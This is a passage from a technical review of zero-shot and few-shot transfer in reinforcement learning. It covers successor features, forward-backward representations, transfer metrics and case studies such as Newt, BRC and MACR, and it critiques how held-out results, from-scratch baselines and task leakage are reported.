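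Distance is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Weights of (10, 0) are 9 away from (1, 0) but require the same behaviour, whereas (−1, 0) is only 2 away and makes apples something to avoid. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case in which an agent can either stay where it is for a reward of 0 or end the episode for a reward of w. It should end the episode if w is positive and stay if w is negative. After training on one task with positive w and one with negative w, generalised policy improvement is optimal for every w, however large. A network that interpolates the best return, max(w, 0), has to reproduce the sharp bend at 0 from a few points.

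Barreto and co-workers tested the method on a simulated arm that had to reach one of 12 targets. The agent trained on four of them, and its performance also improved on the other eight, for which it had no dedicated policies. However, the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so they already included the test targets. Each task's weights were a one-hot code, which puts any two targets √2 apart in weight space whether they are neighbours or on opposite sides of the arm, so the bound could not be used to distinguish easy test targets from hard ones.

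### Universal successor features

Generalised policy improvement fails when the new task needs a behaviour that none of the old policies contains. Borsa and co-workers illustrate this with a traveller who wants coffee and food. The best café has (coffee, food) features of (1, 0), and the best restaurant has (0, 1). The traveller can go straight to either, or first search the town for a small penalty and then choose from a longer list that includes five places serving both.

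A traveller who wants coffee and food equally has weights of about (0.71, 0.71). Going straight to the café or the restaurant is worth 0.71, while searching and then choosing the best mixed place is worth 0.93. But the agent has only trained on the tasks "coffee" and "food", and both of the policies it learned would still go to the café or the restaurant after a search, for a total of 0.64. Since this is less than 0.71, the agent never searches.

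Their remedy is a network ψ(s, a, z) that takes a second weight vector z as input, where z stands for the policy that is best when the weights are z. The value of that policy on a task with weights w is ψ(s, a, z) · w. If the agent sets z to w, it relies on interpolation, as a universal value function does. If it tries only the z of its training tasks, it performs generalised policy improvement over its old policies. It can also use any other set of z.

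The bound for this method has one term for the distance between w and the nearest z in the set, and another for the network's error at the chosen z. Setting z to w reduces the distance to 0, but the network may be unreliable there. In the traveller example, the combined method quickly performed close to optimally and beat both of its predecessors.

A larger experiment put the agent in a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which it saw through a first-person camera. Each of the four training tasks rewarded one kind of object. The easy test tasks used weights close to the training weights and inside their convex hull, such as (0, 0.9, 0, 0.1). Harder ones included negative weights, which are outside the training range, so the agent had to avoid some objects.

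All the agents generalised fairly well, including ordinary universal value functions, but the agents with successor features did considerably better. Trying the four training policies worked better than setting z to the test weights. Doing both sometimes did worse than trying the training policies alone, especially with negative weights. Borsa and colleagues think that errors in the network at the test weights are a very likely cause.

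The test weights were unseen only in the sense that the agents had never acted on the test tasks. The agents had trained on calculated rewards for similar tasks. During training, they sampled other values of z, used the recorded features to calculate what reward each would have given, and learned policies for them. In the traveller example, these samples came from the whole square that contained the test weights. In the room, they came from a cloud around each training task, which included some negative weights. When Borsa and colleagues widened this cloud, the agent that set z to the test weights improved until it almost matched the one using the training policies.

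### Task vectors from labelled states

In the examples so far, a designer chose the features, so a new task's weights were easy to write down. Many recent methods instead learn the features from recordings without rewards. A person cannot tell what weights a new task should have for learned features, so the system has to estimate them from examples of the reward.

*Forward-backward representations* start from the number of times a policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum, over all states, of visits times reward. The method approximates the visits to state s′, relative to how common s′ is in the recordings, by a product of two learned vectors:

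visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

The forward vector F depends on the current state, the action and the policy, and the backward vector B on the state visited. Multiplying by the reward and adding up over states gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · (average of B(s′) r(s′) over the recorded states)

The agent uses the average in brackets, which is a single vector, as its task vector z. It then takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) note in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that this closely resembles the earlier method, because F corresponds to the successor features and a rescaled B corresponds to the features. The model that Bobrin and co-workers adapted to new dynamics belongs to this family.

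For each test task, Bendib and co-workers revealed the rewards of 5,120 random states. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small dataset with rewards in its definition of zero-shot generalisation. This is a looser use of the term because the agent is given labels that show which states are good, even though the policy's weights stay frozen and the agent doesn't have to act in the new task first.

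How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. If a designer has a formula for the reward, a computer can label stored states with almost no effort, and the labels add little to the formula. If a person has to judge each state, or a robot has to visit it to find its reward, 5,120 labels are a lot of data. Many of them may also carry little information. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) uses 10,000 labelled transitions per task and reports that, when rewards are sparse, fewer than 1% of transitions have a nonzero reward. That would leave fewer than 100 informative examples of success.

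*Function encoders*, which Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, introduced, also need samples of the new reward. They learn a set of basis functions g₁, g₂, … and write each reward as

r ≈ c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + …

Each coefficient is proportional to the average, over the samples, of the reward times the basis function. The agent passes the coefficients to an ordinary policy network as its task embedding. Ingebrand and colleagues prove that this encoding is linear, so if a new reward is a linear combination of two training rewards, its coefficients are the same combination of theirs. The encoder can therefore describe the new reward correctly, but the theorem doesn't cover the policy, which still has to interpolate between coefficients. In a multi-task version of the video game Ms. Pacman, the method's success rate was 20% higher than that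 of other multi-task algorithms.

### Rewards and behaviours out of reach

A weighted sum can only express some rewards. Suppose a walker's reward is the negative squared difference between its speed v and a target v*:

−(v − v*)² = −v² + 2v*v − v*²

For every target speed, this is a weighted sum of the features v², v and 1. But no weights on these features produce a reward of 1 when the walker is within 0.1 m/s of the target and 0 otherwise. That reward is outside the *span* of the features, the set of all their weighted sums.

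*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the bound to such rewards. It adds a term for the greatest difference between the true reward and its approximation within the span. Performance should therefore decline gradually as rewards move away from the span. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies this difference by 200, so a difference of 0.01 can reduce the return by up to 2.

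The training rewards can themselves serve as features without losing anything the original features could express. A policy's successor features are then its ordinary values on each training task. This makes it easier to judge what the agent can handle, because a designer only has to check whether the new reward is roughly a weighted sum of the training rewards.

The training data also limits what the agent can do. If no recording shows a robot doing a backflip, a method that learns only from recordings has little evidence of what the necessary movements would lead to. The agent then has no reliable way to find the behaviour, even if the reward for backflips lies within the span and the labels determine its weights exactly.

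Agents can generalise poorly from camera images even when the data are adequate. Sun and co-workers found that successor methods that generalised well from joint angles and similar measurements did much worse from images. In a task where a walker had to stand, an image-based agent still predicted immediate rewards well, but its estimates of long-term value tracked the actual returns less closely, so the weakness was mainly in the successor features. Training the image encoder separately to predict the effects of actions improved both the value estimates and the returns.

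### A quadcopter on new trajectories

In *Learning to Adapt*, Naveen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested both sides of the training range with a simulated quadcopter. Each task is to follow a different reference trajectory. The penalty grows with the squared error in position and velocity, and a further term discourages unstable flight.

Their method, RepMT-SAC, divides the value differently from successor features. It learns features φ(s, a) that are the same for every task and every policy. If both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, with weights θ and μ(s′), then

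Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ + γ Σ φ(s, a) · μ(s′) V(s′) = φ(s, a) · w

where w = θ + γ Σ μ(s′)V(s′). A network produces w from the task descriptor, which consists of the trajectory's coefficients and a list of upcoming waypoints. The agent needs no labelled samples, so its first attempts at a new trajectory are strictly zero-shot. But the network has to generalise in order to produce w for a new task, whereas successor features give the value of an old policy by multiplication.

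The trajectories are polynomials in time. Training used a few low-degree ones, the "in-distribution" test used mixtures of these, and the "out-of-distribution" test used polynomials of higher degree. Naveen and co-workers then fine-tuned each agent on the higher-degree trajectories for 25,000 iterations, a tenth as many as in the original training, so the final test is few-shot. They compared the method with plain soft actor-critic (SAC) and with CTRL-SAC, which learns features but does not separate what is specific to a task. The table gives mean success rates and standard deviations over five training runs.

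| Method | Training trajectories | Mixtures | Higher degree, before fine-tuning | Higher degree, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepMT-SAC | 100% | 100% | 53.3% ± 50.6 | 100% |
| SAC | 60% ± 54.8 | 60% ± 54.8 | 26.7% ± 27.9 | 40% ± 54.8 |
| CTRL-SAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RepMT-SAC leads SAC by 40 percentage points on the mixtures, but it has the same lead on the training trajectories. Five runs give a result of 60% ± 54.8 if three always succeed and two always fail. Most likely, two SAC runs never learned the training trajectories and the other three handled the mixtures without difficulty. The comparison is therefore evidence that RepMT-SAC trains more reliably, but it provides little evidence about which method generalises better within the span. CTRL-SAC failed even in training, so its zeros provide no evidence about generalisation.

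The mixtures were also a favourable case, because the new rewards were combinations of old ones in the sense that successor features require. The mixture coefficients add up to 1 and the penalty is a squared error, so the reward for a mixed trajectory is the same mixture of the training rewards, apart from a term that the quadcopter cannot influence.

Naveen and colleagues call these mixtures "convex", but they allow coefficients from −1 to 1, and a convex mixture has no negative coefficients. Some mixtures can therefore fall outside the convex hull of the training tasks, such as the sum of two training trajectories minus a third. With three training trajectories and coefficients drawn uniformly, three quarters of the mixtures would be outside the hull. The 100% on mixtures probably includes some moderate extrapolation, which makes it a somewhat stronger result than the word "convex" suggests.

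On the higher-degree trajectories, the average zero-shot success rate of 53.3% combines runs with very different results. If there were three test trajectories, the mean and standard deviation are consistent with two runs that succeeded on all three, one that succeeded on two and two that failed on all of them. The average return was 578 ± 388, against 524 ± 180 for SAC, a difference well within the noise. The difference was much clearer after fine-tuning. Naveen and colleagues report that RepMT-SAC then succeeded every time in all five runs, while SAC rose only from 26.7% to 40%. The shared features evidently made the new trajectories easier to learn, but did not reliably let the quadcopter fly them without fine-tuning.

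### Which rewards to train on

An agent that learns from recordings without rewards has to train on made-up rewards. Its designers usually create these by drawing the task vector z uniformly at random from all directions. Bendib and co-workers argue that most of these rewards hardly distinguish one behaviour from another. If the expected feature totals of two policies differ by a vector of length D, their returns under a random task vector of length 1 in d dimensions typically differ by D/√d. That is about a seventh of D with 50 dimensions and about a thirtieth with 1,000, which training noise can easily mask.

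Their alternative, *behavioural task sampling*, derives its rewards from the recordings. It cuts out random stretches of recorded behaviour, adds up the discounted features in each and rescales the total to length 1. It then fits a probability distribution to these vectors and draws the training tasks from that distribution. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

Bendib and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah, walker and quadruped, with tasks such as running, jumping and flipping. The new sampling raised performance by 20% on average, doing better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. With 750 or 1,000 dimensions, agents trained on uniformly drawn rewards almost failed on the cheetah and the walker, while those trained on behavioural rewards kept most of their performance. Mixing in some uniform rewards usually made results worse.

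Barreto and co-workers' bound suggests a further reason for the improvement. The test tasks reward things that these bodies can do, so drawing training rewards from recorded behaviour probably makes the training rewards more similar to the test rewards. This is useful if future tasks are of the same kind, but it is not evidence that the agent performs better on rewards unlike anything in the recordings. Bendib and co-workers acknowledge that their method may neglect behaviours that are possible but rarely recorded.

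Sparse-TD-JEPA changes the features instead. It builds on TD-JEPA, which learns features by predicting its own future representations and then fits the task vector to the labelled rewards by least squares. If a reward depends on only a few of the 50 features, the fit still gives the others some weight by chance. This blurs the predicted reward, so states near the goal stand out less from the rest.

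Nakshbandi and co-workers added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in each feature vector. Because the vectors have a fixed length, the penalty can only concentrate them on fewer entries. For a vector with 50 entries, the sum is 50 if all entries have the same absolute value and about 7 if only one is nonzero.

This raised the average return on 20 locomotion and point-mass tasks from 661 to 714, and the average success rate on 45 navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks from 38.0% to 48.4%. A forward-backward model scored 648 and 39.0%. The penalty helped in all 13 groups of tasks, but other methods did much better in some of them. In one group of maze tasks, the forward-backward model had a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 26.6% for Sparse-TD-JEPA. In a task with a single cube, the best alternative reached 79.4% and Sparse-TD-JEPA 46.0%.

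Nakshbandi and colleagues also varied the number of labelled transitions, from 10,000 up to the whole dataset. In most of the groups they examined, the sparse features gave reward estimates that tracked progress towards the goal more closely, and this advantage stayed roughly constant as the number of labels grew. So beyond 10,000 labels, the quality of the features limited the estimates more than the number of labels did.

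## Comparing a pretrained policy with training from scratch

A zero-shot return of 50 on a held-out task is hard to judge without knowing how long a new network, trained on that task alone, would take to reach it. If the new network would take minutes, pretraining saved almost nothing, but if it would take weeks, even a mediocre first attempt is valuable. Researchers still make this comparison using the measures set out in Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone's 2009 survey of *transfer learning*, the reuse of what an agent learned on old tasks to learn a new one.

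### Measures from two learning curves

The measures compare two learners on the same new task. Let P(t) be the return of the pretrained policy after t steps of further training. Let S(t) be the return of the from-scratch baseline, which is the same algorithm trained on the new task alone from random initial weights. The returns in this example are invented:

| Steps on the new task | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
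|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 10 | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| Pretrained | 50 | 75 | 85 | 88 |

*Jumpstart* is the difference before any training on the new task:

P(0) − S(0) = 50 − 10 = 40

It is the only one of these measures that needs no training on the new task.

*Steps to a threshold* measures how soon each learner reaches a chosen return y. If the curves first reach y at steps T_P(y) and T_S(y), pretraining saves

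T_S(y) − T_P(y)

steps. The from-scratch learner reaches 80 at 200,000 steps. With straight lines between the measurements, the pretrained one gets there at 150,000, so it saves 50,000 steps.

The *area under the learning curve* adds up the return over the whole of training, so it rewards a learner for being good early. Each stretch of 100,000 steps contributes its average return. In units of 100,000 steps, the areas are

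from scratch: 25 + 60 + 85 = 170

pretrained: 62.5 + 80 + 86.5 = 229

The *transfer ratio* is the area under the pretrained learner's learning curve divided by the area under the curve of the learner trained from scratch. Here it is 229/170, or about 1.35.

*Final performance* is the return at the end of training, and the difference is P(300,000) − S(300,000) = 88 − 90 = −2.

A paper could truthfully report from these two curves that pretraining multiplied the first return by five, cut training by a quarter, or made the final policy slightly worse. The curves cross at about 271,000 steps, so an experiment stopped at 200,000 would not show that the pretrained policy ends up worse.

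The area also depends on when training stops. If both curves stayed flat after 300,000 steps, the ratio would fall to 1.06 at one million steps, and the from-scratch learner would have the larger area after about 3.25 million steps. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 100 to every return changes neither policy but lowers the ratio from 1.35 to 1.13. When returns are negative, as they were for Hua and co-workers' half-cheetah, the better learner's ratio is below 1.

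### What the pretraining cost

Suppose pretraining took 10 million steps. If every new task saves 50,000, the pretraining repays itself after

10,000,000 / 50,000 = 200

such tasks. That number depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | From scratch reaches it at | Pretrained reaches it at | Steps saved | Tasks needed to repay pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125,000 | 0 | 125,000 | 80 |
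| 60 | 150,000 | 40,000 | 110,000 | 91 |
| 80 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 200 |
| 88 | 280,000 | 300,000 | −20,000 | Never |
| 90 | 300,000 | Not within 300,000 | None | Never |

Taylor and Stone distinguish between counting only the time spent on the new task and counting the total, including time spent on the old tasks. Counting only the new task is reasonable if somebody else has already trained and released the model, but the total is the right measure for a laboratory deciding whether to pretrain.

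A step in simulation usually costs much less than a step on a real robot. If a step on the new task cost 20 times as much as a pretraining step, the pretraining in the example would break even after 10 tasks instead of 200.

The result of the comparison can also depend on whether it is measured in environment steps or weight updates. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, trained one agent on 20 humanoid tasks at once and compared it with the best agents that learn each task separately. The shared agent needed about half as many environment steps, but only a fortieth as many weight updates. Anyone estimating what pretraining saves should therefore specify whether experience or computation is the scarce resource.

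### Which baseline answers which question

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random policy | Does the pretrained policy do anything useful at first? |
| Same algorithm from scratch | Does pretraining save training on the new task? |
| Fully trained specialist | How far is the policy from what is achievable? |
| Best old policy, unchanged | Does the agent do more than repeat an old behaviour? |
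| Pretraining on unrelated tasks | Did it matter which tasks the agent trained on? |

A random policy can earn a substantial return on some tasks. In HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, a return of 700 counts as success at both crawling and running, but Nauman and colleagues list the returns of random behaviour as about 273 for crawling and 2 for running. A first return of 280 would therefore be far better than random behaviour at running, but barely better at crawling.

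The from-scratch learner needs a network and settings that suit it, which may differ from the pretrained agent's. Nauman and colleagues found that enlarging an ordinary critic (the network that estimates returns) worsened performance, while enlarging their own design improved it. A from-scratch baseline with an ordinary critic would therefore be needlessly weak if it had to use the pretrained agent's very large network. Their comparison avoids this problem because both learners use the improved design, with settings that earlier work had tuned for single-task training.

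A fully trained specialist gives only an estimate of the best achievable return. The specialists in CompoSuite, for example, failed more often than they succeeded.

Reusing the best old policy is a strong baseline when new tasks resemble old ones. A walker that has learned to run at 5 metres per second will do fairly well on a target of 5.2 metres per second without generalising.

Pretraining on unrelated tasks is a control for the possibility that any pretraining might help a little, for instance by bringing the network's weights and outputs into a reasonable range. *Cross-task transfer* between distant tasks is also a research aim in itself. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* investigates whether a learned model of old environments can speed up learning on distinctly different tasks. The main comparisons in the experiments described next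 leave out pretraining on unrelated tasks, so they cannot separate the benefit of related tasks from that of pretraining in general.

### Held-out tests with a from-scratch curve

Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) made this comparison in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, using an agent called Newt. Newt extends TD-MPC2, the agent from which EZ-M takes its table of task vectors. Like EZ-M, Newt plans with a learned model of its environment, but its task descriptor is a sentence about the body and the goal. They trained Newt for 100 million steps in total on MMBench, a benchmark whose 200 tasks range from controlling robot arms and walking bodies to playing video games. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 20 held-out tasks, without demonstrations.

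| Learner | Score before training | Score after 100,000 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newt, pretrained | 0.192 | 0.868 | 0.676 |
| From scratch | 0.013 | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The jumpstart is 0.179. If the fresh agent had improved linearly, it would have matched Newt's first score after about 38,000 steps, a small saving compared with the 100 million steps of pretraining. More than half of Newt's final lead over the fresh agent came during fine-tuning.

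The held-out tasks may have been easier than the training tasks. Agents trained from scratch averaged 0.480 on them after 100,000 steps, whereas Newt averaged 0.438 on its 200 training tasks after about 500,000 steps on each. Learning one task is easier than learning 200, so this comparison is not conclusive. Still, a final score of 0.868 doesn't mean that Newt could learn most of its training tasks that well in 100,000 steps.

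Newt's full cost is also well above 100 million steps. It learned partly from demonstrations, 10 to 40 for each training task, which came from 200 specialist agents. Each specialist had trained for 5 million steps, which makes a billion steps altogether. If a specialist can master a new task in 5 million steps, pretraining can save at most that much on it. Even at that rate, it would take 20 new tasks to repay Newt's own training and 220 to repay the specialists' training as well. With a saving of 500,000 steps per task, the numbers would be 200 and 2,200. (This calculation gives no credit for Newt's ability to do the 200 old tasks.)

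Nauman and colleagues held out harder tasks. Five were the hardest in Meta-World by an earlier ranking, three were the hardest of a set of humanoid locomotion tasks, and seven were difficult manipulation tasks for a humanoid with hands. Their agent, BRC, is a standard actor-critic method with a very large critic and a lookup table of task embeddings. On these 15 tasks, they compared three learners:

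- a fresh agent
- an agent that started from the pretrained weights
- a fresh agent that started with the recorded experience from pretraining

The agent with pretrained weights learned faster than the fresh one and earned higher returns throughout training than the agent with the old recordings. The pretrained agent did not outperform the agent with recordings because it had more data, since both drew on the same old experience. Nauman and colleagues say the exact reason needs further study, but suggest that old recordings distort the mixture of data that a new network learns from, whereas pretrained weights do not.

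On the new tasks of running, jumping hurdles and finding a way through a maze, final performance was better after pretraining on six humanoid tasks than on three, and better with larger networks. This is some evidence that the content of pretraining matters, though all the pretraining tasks used the same body as the new ones.

World-model pretraining can also use data that is easier to collect. *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses recordings without rewards or expert behaviour. Over 72 tasks, its method's total score was about 35% higher than that of two widely used methods that learn from scratch. However, the method also uses retrieved recordings and guidance while it learns the new task, so the 35% gain reflects the whole system and not the pretrained weights alone.

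### A comparison of two pretrained agents

Comparing two pretrained agents answers a narrower question. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Newt against MR.Q, an agent that does not plan. MR.Q trains its state encoder to predict the next encoded state, the reward and whether the episode will end. It uses these predictions only to improve the encoder and selects actions with a standard actor-critic method.

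Both agents trained on the 200 tasks for 10 million steps, a tenth of Newt's original budget. Obando-Ceron and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 200,000 steps on each of 28 held-out tasks.

| Agent | Before fine-tuning | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Newt | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

MR.Q reached 0.55 in half as many steps as Newt, and it finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. But this test has no from-scratch curve, so it doesn't show how much either agent gained from pretraining. MR.Q may learn faster from any starting point. On the 200 training tasks, it already led by 0.11 to 0.08 after 2 million steps. To show that MR.Q transfers better, one would have to compare each pretrained agent with the same agent trained from scratch.

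The from-scratch results from Hansen and colleagues cannot reliably replace the curve missing from the later test, because the two tests average over different numbers of held-out tasks (20 and 28). Their agent trained from scratch scored 0.480 after 100,000 steps, and the pretrained Newt in the later test scored 0.48 at the same point. This match may be a coincidence, so it does not show that the 10 million steps of pretraining had no effect. The drop in pretrained Newt's score from 0.868 to 0.48 also cannot be attributed to the shorter pretraining alone.

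*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) introduces MMBench2, a newer dataset with another held-out set of 10 newly proposed tasks. Results on all these sets will be comparable only if someone runs the same baselines on each.

### Retrieving an old embedding

An agent that keeps its task embeddings in a lookup table can reuse an old embedding for a new task. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with MACR in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*. They start from a TD-MPC2 model trained on 70 tasks and add 10 new ones, five for a robot arm and five for other simulated bodies.

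On each new task, the agent first takes 500 random actions. MACR then tries each old embedding in the model and measures how well the model predicts what happened. The embedding with the smallest error in predicting the next encoded state goes to the modules that handle dynamics. MACR keeps that choice fixed and selects another embedding for the reward, value and policy modules, based on the errors in predicted rewards and values. The main experiments use only embeddings from old tasks in the same family with the same number of action dimensions.

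For a walker that has to run forwards, MACR selected the dynamics embedding from "walk backwards" and the control embedding from "run backwards" in all three runs. The selection varied more between runs for the robot arm. For closing a box, the dynamics embedding always came from placing an object past a wall, but the control embedding came from reaching in one run, pressing a button in another and opening a tap in the third.

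Shen and colleagues call the first score after retrieval zero-shot, but it is few-shot in this report's terms because retrieval uses 500 transitions and their rewards. The score averaged 10.0 out of 100. After 100,000 steps on each task, it was 73.4, compared with 67.4 without retrieval. The standard deviations over three runs were almost 7 points, so the benefit of retrieval is uncertain.

The first score also depended on which random actions were drawn. When Shen and colleagues repeated the retrieval with a larger model and three different sets of 500 actions, the scores were 15.2, 6.2 and 8.2.

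All the baselines in this study were pretrained, so the results don't show how much of the 73.4 an agent trained from scratch could have reached in the same number of steps.

One baseline, ClonEx, does reuse the best old policy, and MACR had the higher first score. But to keep the budgets equal, ClonEx tried each of the 70 old policies for only seven steps. Episodes on the walker and similar tasks last 500 steps, and seven steps are hardly enough to see whether a walker will stay upright. The comparison is a fair test of two ways of searching with about 500 steps, but it doesn't establish that MACR's starting policy was better than the best old policy. For the learning curves, ClonEx did try each old policy for a full episode, but this took 35,000 steps per task for these bodies.

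Unlike the other tests, MACR also requires one network to learn all 10 new tasks and keep the 70 old ones. Its training penalises changes in the network's outputs on stored examples of the old tasks. The network retained 93.5% of the original model's average score on those tasks, compared with only 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Taylor and Stone's measures would not capture this loss, since they all concern performance on the new task. Hansen and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate copy of Newt for each held-out task, which required storing 20 networks.

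Nauman and colleagues tested retrieval on a simulated hand that had learned to manipulate 85 objects. They gave it 29 new objects, kept all weights frozen, and used 300 transitions to choose an old embedding. The hand succeeded more than 90% of the time.

A simpler baseline, choosing an old embedding at random, also worked satisfactorily, and the agent could manipulate most of the new objects with most of the old embeddings. The new objects included a Rubik's cube, a lemon and three Lego pieces, while training had included a cube, an orange and ten other Lego pieces. The agent probably needed little new behaviour, so its success is weak evidence that it could find the right embedding for a task that required new behaviour.

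### When pretraining does not help

*Negative transfer* occurs when training on old tasks makes an agent perform worse on a new task than an agent trained from scratch. Detecting it requires a from-scratch learning curve for each task, because an average over tasks can hide it. In Newt and BRC, pretraining clearly helps on held-out tasks on average, but it could still hurt on some of them.

Joint training provides more detailed evidence, although it concerns the training tasks. Nauman and colleagues trained BRC on 26 Atari video games, both as one shared agent and as 26 separate agents. On a scale where human performance is 1, the shared agent averaged 0.849 and the separate ones 0.667. Yet the separate agents did better on more than half of the games. In Bank Heist, sharing lowered the score from 960 to 105. In Boxing it raised the score from about 0 to 45, and because a human scores only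 12 in that game, Boxing alone accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the averages. (The separate agent's score for Ms. Pacman is identical to its score for Kung Fu Master, which looks like a copying error. Of the other 25 games, the separate agents won 14.)

*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another agent on 26 Atari games. The agent, shared across the games, had a higher mean score than 26 specialists but a lower median. The paper takes the higher mean as evidence of positive transfer overall, but the lower median suggests that the benefit was concentrated in a minority of games.

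Similarity between tasks probably explains part of this. In BRC's experiments, training together on tasks that shared a body usually helped, while mixing different bodies helped in some cases and slightly slowed learning in others. On Atari and two other task families, Newt often did no better than simple imitation of the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks in those families have too little in common.

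An old task also has to be learned well before it can help with a new one. MACR made little progress in teaching a one-legged robot to hop forwards. The original model had scored only 0.22 on hopping backwards and 0.47 on standing with the same body, so it had little skill to transfer. The choice of what to reuse matters too. When Shen and colleagues selected a single embedding by its reward and value errors and used it for every module, the final score on the new tasks was 65.8, compared with 67.4 without retrieval. This was no gain, though the difference is well within the noise.

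Narrow pretraining can harm generalisation. For example, Korniak and co-workers' robot policy became worse at handling unseen objects after reinforcement learning on a single task.

Long training may also leave a network less able to learn. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained on multiple tasks without MR.Q's encoder and its prediction losses, many units in the critic became *dormant*, meaning that they stopped responding to almost any input. Such a network could start a new task with a good policy and still improve more slowly than a newly initialised one. Obando-Ceron and colleagues did not test whether dormancy slowed learning on the held-out tasks.

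### Does a high jumpstart predict faster learning?

A pretrained agent can reach a threshold sooner without learning any faster. In the invented example, the pretrained agent starts at 50 and needs 150,000 steps to reach 80. The from-scratch learner needs 200,000 steps to reach 80, but only 75,000 of those come after it reaches 50. The pretrained agent reaches 80 first because it starts higher, though its lead shrinks from 125,000 steps at 50 to 50,000 at 80.

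Newt was an exception to this pattern, as it started higher than the fresh agent and also gained more over the next 100,000 steps. MR.Q started slightly above Newt and gained slightly more in the first 100,000 steps of fine-tuning (0.42 against 0.39), after which both gained 0.07. These results are consistent with a link between a good start and fast learning, but each comparison involves only two agents, which differed in more than their starting scores.

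Shen and colleagues' baselines are a better test, because two of them began from the same pretrained model and chose embeddings in the same way. The baseline that replayed stored data from the old tasks during fine-tuning learned the new tasks well, but the one that penalised changes to weights important for the old tasks learned little. The difference came from the fine-tuning method, so the initial score could not have predicted it. Naveen and co-workers' quadcopter agents likewise had similar average returns on the new trajectories at first, but very different success rates after fine-tuning.

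A low jumpstart can also result from a bad descriptor, even when the weights contain useful skills. Hansen and colleagues gave Newt manipulation tasks with objects whose names had not appeared in its training instructions. They then replaced the name with "cube", which was incorrect but had appeared in training.

| Instruction | Success before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Push the object, unfamiliar name | 0.3% |
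| Push the object, called "cube" | 21.0% |
| Pick up the object, unfamiliar name | 10.5% |
| Pick up the object, called "cube" | 0% |

The weights were identical in each pair, so the difference in jumpstart did not come from what Newt had learned about pushing or picking up. Fine-tuning could probably correct the effect of a misleading word quickly. Hansen and colleagues kept the unfamiliar instructions in their main transfer test. This is the more honest choice, but it may understate how much Newt could reuse.

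Performance can even fall when reinforcement learning begins. After Newt had pretrained on demonstrations, its planner at first chose worse actions than its policy network alone, because its estimates of future return were still inaccurate. Cheng and colleagues describe how an agent learns these estimates from one policy's actions, while its planner searches among other actions and tends to pick those whose value it overestimates. Hansen and colleagues therefore biased Newt's planner towards the pretrained policy at the start of reinforcement learning, and reduced this bias to zero over the first 12% of training.

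## What can make a zero-shot result look better than it is

A policy can score well on held-out tasks for reasons other than generalisation. Readers can often detect these reasons from a paper's task lists and settings, and experimenters can rule out several with a few extra test runs.

### Leakage

*Leakage* means that information about the test tasks reached the policy or its developers before the test. In the simplest case, a test task was also a training task. *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Prompt-DT, a Decision Transformer whose task descriptor is a few steps of an expert demonstration. One of the paper's task families, Cheetah-dir, has only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, and the training and test sets each contain both.

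Xu and colleagues state this openly. But *HarmoDT* (2024) counts Cheetah-dir among its unseen tasks, and *Task-Aware Harmony Multi-Task Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the two identical sets under the heading "Unseen Tasks". *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* (2024) kept the split so that its results could be compared with earlier ones, and such a fault spreads from paper to paper in this way. A reader can find it by comparing the training and test task lists.

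Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Another of these families, Ant-dir, has 50 running directions, five of them for testing. The tasks are numbered in order of angle, and both neighbours of every test direction are used for training. If the directions are evenly spaced around the circle, each test direction is 7.2° from a training direction on either side. A robot that ran in one of those training directions would lose less than 1% of its speed towards the goal (1 − cos 7.2°). Papers should therefore give each test task's distance from the nearest training task, which requires knowing what the agent trained on. Witty and colleagues point out that an evaluator without the training episodes may unknowingly test an agent in states it has already visited.

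Test tasks can also leak through the experimenter's choices, such as using test scores to choose which saved version of a policy to report. Suppose a policy's true score stays at 50 throughout training, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 20 saved versions will then score about 59 on average. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that reporting maximum scores inflates results in this way.

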